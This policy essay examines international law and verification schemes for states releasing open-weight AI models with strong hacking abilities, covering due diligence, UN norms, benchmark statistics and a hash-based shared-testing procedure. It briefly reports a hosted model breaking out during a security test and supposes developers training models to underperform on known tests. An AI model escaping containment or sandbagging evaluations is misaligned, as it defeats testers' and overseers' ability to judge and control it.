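The standard is due diligence, which means taking the precautions a responsible government would take. A state doesn't breach it just because harm occurs.

For a dangerous model, by Commey's baseline estimate, six months would give selected defenders a far better chance of getting their protection in place than the two weeks Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3.

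But the articles never became a treaty, and they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The drafters had things like pollution in mind. A hospital losing its ventilators is a physical harm, but publishing a model leads to it only if somebody else decides to attack the hospital.

### The UN norms on cyber tools

The UN has norms that fit hacking more closely. In 2015 a group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 of them, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Three bear on the release of a dangerous model:

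- states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology;
- states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious software tools and techniques;
- states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share the remedies.

The norm against spreading malicious tools is the closest thing to an existing international rule on releasing a hacking model. Its weakness is that "malicious" is ambiguous. A program that only writes ransomware would clearly count, but a general coding model that can also write ransomware might not. The entry on malicious code in China's October draft has the same ambiguity.

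The norms are also voluntary, so a state that ignores them breaks no law unless its conduct also violates a binding duty.

### Whether a state answers for strangers' misuse

Suppose the state lets the developer publish the hospital-hacking model, and a gang in a third country uses it to shut down a hospital in Manila. The state almost certainly isn't responsible for the attack itself. Under international law, private people's acts normally count as a state's own only if the state directs or controls them, and this state didn't know the gang existed.

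The United States trained and armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and gave them a manual on guerrilla warfare. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by producing and distributing the manual. But the court did not hold it responsible for any violations the rebels then committed.

The state might still be responsible for its own failure to take precautions. The home ban would be strong evidence because it proves that officials knew about the danger. In the Corfu case, the judges had to infer what Albania knew, whereas a state that restricts a model after testing it has a written record of what it knew.

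The case is weaker on territory. The fumes came from Canada and the mines were in Albanian waters, but the gang attacks Manila from its own computers in a third country. Only the upload happened in the releasing state. A court would have to decide that publishing a dangerous tool is itself a harmful use of territory, and no international court has done so.

The releasing state would probably also argue that the gang could have used another country's model. The ICJ rejected a similar excuse in its 2007 ruling on Serbia's failure to prevent genocide in Bosnia. It held that a state can't escape responsibility by showing that its own efforts would have been insufficient, because several states acting together might have succeeded. The ruling concerned a specific treaty duty, but the same reasoning applies to the excuse that someone else would have released the model anyway.

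Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue for a stronger legal obligation. They think states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious or irreversible harm, though they acknowledge that the principle's exact legal meaning is disputed. Even if they are right, a duty to prevent extinction would do little for the hospital in Manila, and it would mostly cover disasters that a selfish state already has reason to prevent.

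A binding duty of due diligence could change the state's decision even if it required compensation for only about 8% of the harm abroad, which would cancel the 2.3 units the state gains. But if the state had only a 10% chance of having to pay, it would need to owe compensation for about 77% of the harm to have the same effect. The chance may well be lower, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and neither China nor the United States accepts it in general.

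### What importing states can do

Importing states can act without waiting for the releasing state or a court. In July 2026 the American government considered acting against Chinese open models, although its main complaint wasn't that they were dangerous.

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot on July 22 of distilling Anthropic's Fable. He also alleged that the company had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand and a platform built to avoid detection. A few hours later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that open source was "not open season on American IP" and that the government might impose sanctions or use the Entity List, as it had against NSO.

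Stout argues that these measures wouldn't stop Americans from using the model. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would limit what American companies could sell to it, but not what Americans could download. The president's emergency economic powers don't extend to "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The government has a stronger legal position when it targets transactions and services, for example by forbidding federal agencies to buy a product.

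He would rather have American labs protect their APIs, since the alleged copying happened through them. Anthropic had disclosed that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Better API protection would help against distillation, but not against a dangerous model trained without distillation.

Washington had better evidence of the danger than one would expect from its public argument. On July 23, four days before Moonshot posted K3's weights, British and American government testers published an assessment of the model's hacking abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The importing states therefore had some information before the release, but no agreed rule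 about what test result would justify asking China to stop it.

The American government then left open models out of its own voluntary safety reviews, according to MacCarthy, apparently after a campaign by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. He notes that the next version of Meta's Muse Spark could skip the review simply because Meta planned to publish its weights, even though the hosted version 1.1 had broken out during a security test.

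MacCarthy wants the United States to make its safety requirements a condition of access to the American market for all models, foreign and domestic. That could deter a releasing state that needs the market. If one importer accounted for more than about 38% of the state's 6 units of gain from foreign release, it could eliminate the state's net gain of 2.3 units by closing its market. An importer that accounted for 1% would reduce the state's gain by only 0.06 units. Small countries would therefore have to act together or rely on a large one, whose priorities may be quite different from theirs.

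Labels are cheaper than bans, but buyers would learn little about a model's danger from the country-of-origin labels that people in Washington discussed, since models from either China or the United States can be harmless or dangerous. A label with test results would help hospitals and companies choose. It wouldn't discourage a gang, which might even use the results to find a dangerous model.

The threat of a response has to come before the weights are released, because later sanctions may deter the next release but can't recall the model. In November, Bessent again called Chinese models dangerous and said that attackers were using them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His remedy was for American labs to stay ahead, which at best indirectly protects a hospital in another country.

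### Sovereignty, research and access

Each of these rules has drawbacks, and some of those drawbacks would fall on the foreigners the rules are meant to protect.

Governments may object on grounds of sovereignty, because they don't like foreigners deciding what their companies may publish. At the UN in September, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But the country where the harm occurs is sovereign too, and the Trail ruling limited one state's freedom because its neighbour had the same right to control its own territory.

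Importing states have a stronger version of this objection. Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI. When the American order of June 2026 took Anthropic's best models offline, businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without notice or any contractual remedy. A copy of an open model protects against such a loss. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping open models as a hedge and negotiating guarantees of access to closed ones.

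A releasing state could promise vetted hospitals and security teams abroad the same access as those at home, and not to withdraw it without notice. Such guarantees would make a ban on dangerous open releases much easier to accept, though they would be only as reliable as the government that made them.

**Freedom to publish research.** In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the US government for the right to publish encryption code. A panel of appeal judges ruled in 1999 that the export rules violated free speech, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Courts have not settled whether model weights, which no human can read, have the same protection. A rule could restrict only the weights, leaving researchers free to publish papers, methods and test results. It would still hinder some research, since independent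 study of a model often requires its weights.

The objection is awkward for a government with an asymmetric policy. Such a government has already decided that the model is dangerous enough to restrict at home, so it can't easily defend publication abroad on principle.

**Developing countries' claim to access.** At a Security Council meeting on September 23, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The worry is reasonable because rich countries could use safety as an excuse to keep the best models for themselves. At the same meeting, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his team had used a Chinese open model against the July attack because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked the team's attempts to defend itself.

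A narrow rule would take away little of this access, because it would apply only to models that the releasing state considered too dangerous for its own public. Poorer countries could still download all the others. The rule would hurt defenders who need the most capable hacking tools and can't get approval. But poorer countries also often have the least money to repair a hospital's systems after an attack. Their governments might reasonably disagree about whether access or protection matters more, and so far they have had little say in it.

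### What governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026, governments had announced no agreement that would stop a state from releasing a dangerous model abroad or even require it to warn anyone first.

Presidents Trump and Xi first discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In Washington in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

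The channel is for incidents, so a warning would come after something had gone wrong. It could also be used to give notice before a release, but the governments would first have to agree on what deserves a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, which are much closer to what is needed, but China's public summary didn't mention them.

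At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement to establish minimum safeguards, but doesn't describe them.

Sarah Kreps, a Cornell political scientist, told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that joint action is very difficult because both value AI for global competition.

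The World AI Cooperation Organization has a broader membership but no known rule on dangerous releases. Its founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South, and Roytburg says it appeals by sharing AI with countries that don't want to depend on a few American companies. Members who joined for access may be slow to support limits on it. But the organisation includes both a major releasing state and many importing ones, so it would be well suited to agreeing on advance notice.

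The UN has mostly created forums for discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance, but neither can make binding rules. At the Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify it. A ban on use would not settle whether a state may publish a model that makes such weapons easier to build.

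Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle.

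## How compliance could be checked

A rule against asymmetric release does little good if other countries can't tell whether a state is following it. If a treaty forbade states to release abroad the models they restrict at home, inspectors would have to confirm that each state applies the same limits to foreign releases as to domestic ones.

Inspectors would have no trouble finding an open-weight release, because a company can't secretly publish a model for everybody to download, even if it trained the model in secret. But they couldn't visit everyone who downloaded it, the way arms inspectors can visit an armoury to see who holds the rifles. The checks therefore have to concentrate on the model itself and on the decision to publish it.

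### What inspectors would have to establish

To show that a state had broken the treaty, inspectors would need to establish most of the following claims. Public weights would help them establish only some of these.

| Claim | Can public weights settle it? | What else inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| The state restricts models above a certain level of danger at home | No | A declaration of the rule and of the tests behind it |
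| The released model is above that level | Largely | An agreed test |
| People at home and abroad get different versions | Only if the developer publishes both | Access to the hosted versions in both countries |
| A particular developer made the model | Sometimes | The developer's records, or intelligence |
| The state allowed the release | No | Licensing records, and intelligence about what officials knew |

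Anyone can read a published law, but governments also restrict models at home by letter or by word of mouth. The American order of June 2026 was a letter to one company, Anthropic, and a less outspoken company might have withdrawn its models without explaining why. States would therefore have to declare informal restrictions too, along with the test results that led to them. Otherwise foreign testers could measure a model precisely and still not know whether it was over the home country's limit. Some governments would resist, because a result showing that a model can shut down the country's hospital networks also shows that the hospitals are vulnerable.

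If a developer posts a model's weights at home on ModelScope and abroad on Hugging Face, inspectors can compare the files' cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from each file's contents. Changing even one number in a file changes its hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash, so matching hashes show that the two files are identical.

Hosted models are much harder to compare. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) warns that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially for safeguards. The findings therefore don't show what Z.ai's hosted customers get, in China or elsewhere. To find out, inspectors would need accounts in both countries, and the provider might recognise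 those accounts and treat them differently.

**The developer.** Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) states that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Outsiders can check this kind of claim by comparing the models' weights, because further training usually leaves many of them close to their old values. The same method could expose a developer that published a variant of its own model under another name. It wouldn't work on an anonymous model trained from scratch. Inspectors would then depend on intelligence, such as intercepted messages or an informant, which governments are often unwilling to share.

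A licence proves that the state allowed a release, and China's new registration duty creates a record even where no licence exists. But foreigners can't normally see these records, which may not show whether officials understood the danger. A treaty could avoid that problem by making each state answerable for every open release by a developer on its territory, unless the developer's weights were stolen. Inspectors would then have to prove where the developer was, which is much easier than proving what an official knew.

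### Tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Government testers have already measured a foreign model's hacking ability in some detail. One of their main tools is ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The test awards credit for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run any program on the target.

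CAISI found that GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Across several tests, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which had come out about four months earlier.

CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, in science and mathematics, to make sure it had set the model up properly. An agreement would need this kind of check, because a badly configured model can look safer than it is.

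CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a bad purpose. If a state's domestic rule required models to refuse malicious requests, GLM-5.2 might pass or fail depending on which of these tests the state used. Users can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so an agreement on open release should rely mainly on tests of capability.

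The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20.

The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The network had no active defenders and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so K3 would probably do worse against a company that defends its network well.

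The closed models ran without their external filters in these capability tests, so, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the comparison is not with the models customers normally get. For a treaty on open weights, this is a reasonable way to test.

### How testers rated GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 was a much bigger step. Z.ai reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that its ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

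CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the best at hacking of the open models it had evaluated and put it about four months behind the American frontier, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

Several of these testers have an interest in the outcome. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and Z.ai wants customers to think its model is powerful. Their broad agreement is more convincing than any one result, and it was possible because they could all get the same weights.

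A treaty would change the incentives of developers such as Z.ai. Developers now advertise high scores and sometimes claim more than testers find. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on its own software test. If a high score could block a release, developers would have a reason to understate what their models can do, or even to train them to do badly on a known test, so testers would need some tasks that developers had never seen.

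### Fifty successes against fifty-six

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had considered too dangerous for general release. EconoTimes reports that GLM-5.3 achieved a complete attack in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%.

The ExploitBench success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

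√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, from about −3 to +6 points. The results are therefore compatible with anything from GLM-5.3 being better by 3 points to Mythos Preview being better by 6.

The attempts were almost certainly not independent. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so the 410 attempts were probably ten at each task. A model that can exploit a particular flaw will often succeed again on the next try, and one that can't will fail all ten. Ten tries at one flaw therefore provide less evidence about a model's general ability than single tries at ten different flaws.

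In the extreme case, where each model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the 410 attempts would provide only as much information as 41 independent ones. The interval would then run from about −13 to +16 points if the two models' successes were unrelated. But if both models tend to succeed at the same tasks, comparing them task by task could make the interval much narrower. The totals don't show which case is closer to the truth, so testers working under a treaty should publish results for each task.

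The test doesn't prove that the models are equally capable either. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.5 points would require about 8,200 attempts per model, even if the attempts were independent. Fasano and colleagues, who ran the comparison for Anthropic, conclude more cautiously that both models are strong at building complete attacks on their own. That is probably more useful for deciding whether to publish weights than knowing which model is slightly ahead.

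### Setting a limit that testers can apply

Suppose a treaty forbids publishing any model that succeeds in more than 10% of ExploitBench attempts. GLM-5.3's measured rate of 12.2% is over the limit, but its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 15%, again assuming independent attempts. Z.ai could argue that the true rate might be 9%.

The treaty would have to say whether a model may be published when its interval includes the limit, as GLM-5.3's does. If the treaty forbade publication only when the whole interval was above the limit, GLM-5.3 would pass, but developers would benefit from running small, uninformative tests, because fewer attempts make the interval wider. It would be better to allow publication only when the whole interval is below the limit. GLM-5.3 would then fail, and the developer of a safe model would have a reason to pay for more testing.

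Test conditions matter just as much. Z.ai also reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks. Kimi K3 solved 36 of them (about 4%) with a two-hour limit per task and 70 (about 8%) with a six-hour limit. If the maximum score allowed were 5%, K3 would pass or fail depending on how long the testers let it run.

Rules based on succeeding "at least once" have a similar problem, because the result depends on the number of tries. A model with a 5% chance of completing an attack on each try has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 tries. The second figure may be more relevant to real attackers, who can try again, but the treaty would have to fix the number of tries.

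Whether a model exceeds a capability limit can depend on which skill is tested. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, Z.ai reports 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into attacks, Sol scores 76.5% and GLM-5.3 scores 54.4%. A limit on finding flaws would treat the two models alike, and it would also cover many tools that defenders use.

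A treaty could instead require open releases to stay a certain time behind the best closed models, but testers disagree about how far behind a given model is. A five-month rule would have blocked GLM-5.3 under CAISI's estimate that it was four months behind, but allowed it under Epoch AI's longer estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

A model that passes the test could later exceed the limit, because people can keep training it after its release. All of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training, and Z.ai says the model's hacking skills developed faster than the company expected. Few outsiders could match that work, but a test on the day of release measures only what the model can do at that point. The limit should be low enough to allow for some later improvement, and testers should try training the model further themselves before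 they pass it.

### Results that arrive too late

Testing takes weeks, but open weights cannot be recalled once they are released. The governments published their results on the three Chinese models as follows.

| Model | Announced | Weights published | Government results published | Time from weights to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | June 16 | July 17 | 31 days after |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | July 27 | July 23 | 4 days before |
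| GLM-5.3 | August 14 | About August 28 | September 17 | About 20 days after |

CAISI (2026) completed its work on GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the release, and published it nine days later. That was quick for a government, but anyone who wanted the weights could already have downloaded them. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 has shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. If CAISI's September assessment had shown that GLM-5.3 exceeded an agreed limit, other countries could have punished China or prepared their defences, but could not have prevented the release.

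Late results can still guide penalties and help reviewers decide about the developer's next model. Japan's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out about two months after the weights, but it could help Japanese companies decide which systems to fix first.

The British and American testers could report on K3 before its weights came out because Moonshot had opened hosted access to the model 11 days earlier. But the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to a selection of their tests. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. Testers would learn more from the weights themselves, or from a hosted version set up for them.

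### Notice, staged release and shared testing

Three procedures could give other states information before the weights are public. They differ mainly in who produces the information and how much outsiders can trust it.

**Pre-release notice** takes the least effort, but other countries must rely on the developer's claims about what the model can do. The notice period also has to be long enough to allow a response. CAISI needed 22 days for GLM-5.2 with full access to the weights, so the two weeks that Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3 would have been too short for the same work. A 30-day period would have left about a week to respond.

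**Staged release**, which Z.ai planned for GLM-5.3, produces evidence from actual use while the developer can still stop the release. But the developer picks the early partners and decides alone whether to go ahead. Staged release would help verify a treaty only if the partners included foreign testers.

Early partners may also be using a safer product than the one released later. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai's protections for GLM-5.3 included systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Foreign testers would need to try the model without these protections. CAISI tested the closed American models that way, which suggests developers can give government testers a version that the public doesn't get.

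**Shared testing** would give the most reliable information. Testers from several countries would examine the actual weights before publication, using some common tests and some of their own. The joint British and American work on K3 is a modest precedent, but the two governments are allied with each other and are rivals of China, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept their verdict as binding. Chinese testers would have to take part, along with some from countries that mostly import models, and the same team would have to test American open models.

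Governments usually worry that foreign testers will steal a model. This is less of an obstacle for open-weight models, since the developer plans to publish the weights within weeks. But if a model fails the tests, foreign officials will have had access to a hacking tool that was too dangerous to publish, and their own hackers might want it.

The testers could avoid holding a copy of the model by bringing their tests to guarded machines in the releasing state and leaving with only the scores. The developer might then learn the secret tests and train its next model to pass them, so the testers would have to replace them regularly.

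A workable procedure could combine notice with shared testing:

1. The developer finishes the model and gives its government the file's hash.
2. The government notifies the other members, declares any limits it applies to the model at home and proposes a release date at least 60 days away.
3. An international team confirms that it has the file with that hash, tests it and sends every member the results.
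4. If the model is under the limit, the developer publishes it.
5. Anyone can compute the hash of the published file and confirm that it is the one the team tested.

The 60 days are a guess that assumes about three weeks for testing, with the rest for repeating doubtful results and fixing urgent flaws. Any change to the weights, even a harmless correction, would produce a new hash, so the team would need a quick way to approve small changes.

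The procedure wouldn't work for a model that the developer hosts abroad, because outsiders can't see which file a server is running and the developer can replace it at any time. Inspectors would need continuing access to the servers, or would have to test the model regularly through ordinary customer accounts. Private transfers of weights would be even harder to detect, since neither side has to tell anyone. But in both cases, a state that learned of a violation could order the developer to close the service or stop further transfers.

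For open weights, skipping the procedure would be much easier to prove than exceeding a capability limit. If a large model appeared online and no testing team had recorded its hash, other states would know within hours that somebody had broken the rules, without having to settle whether the model's success rate was 9% or 15%. They would still need to trace the developer if the upload was anonymous.
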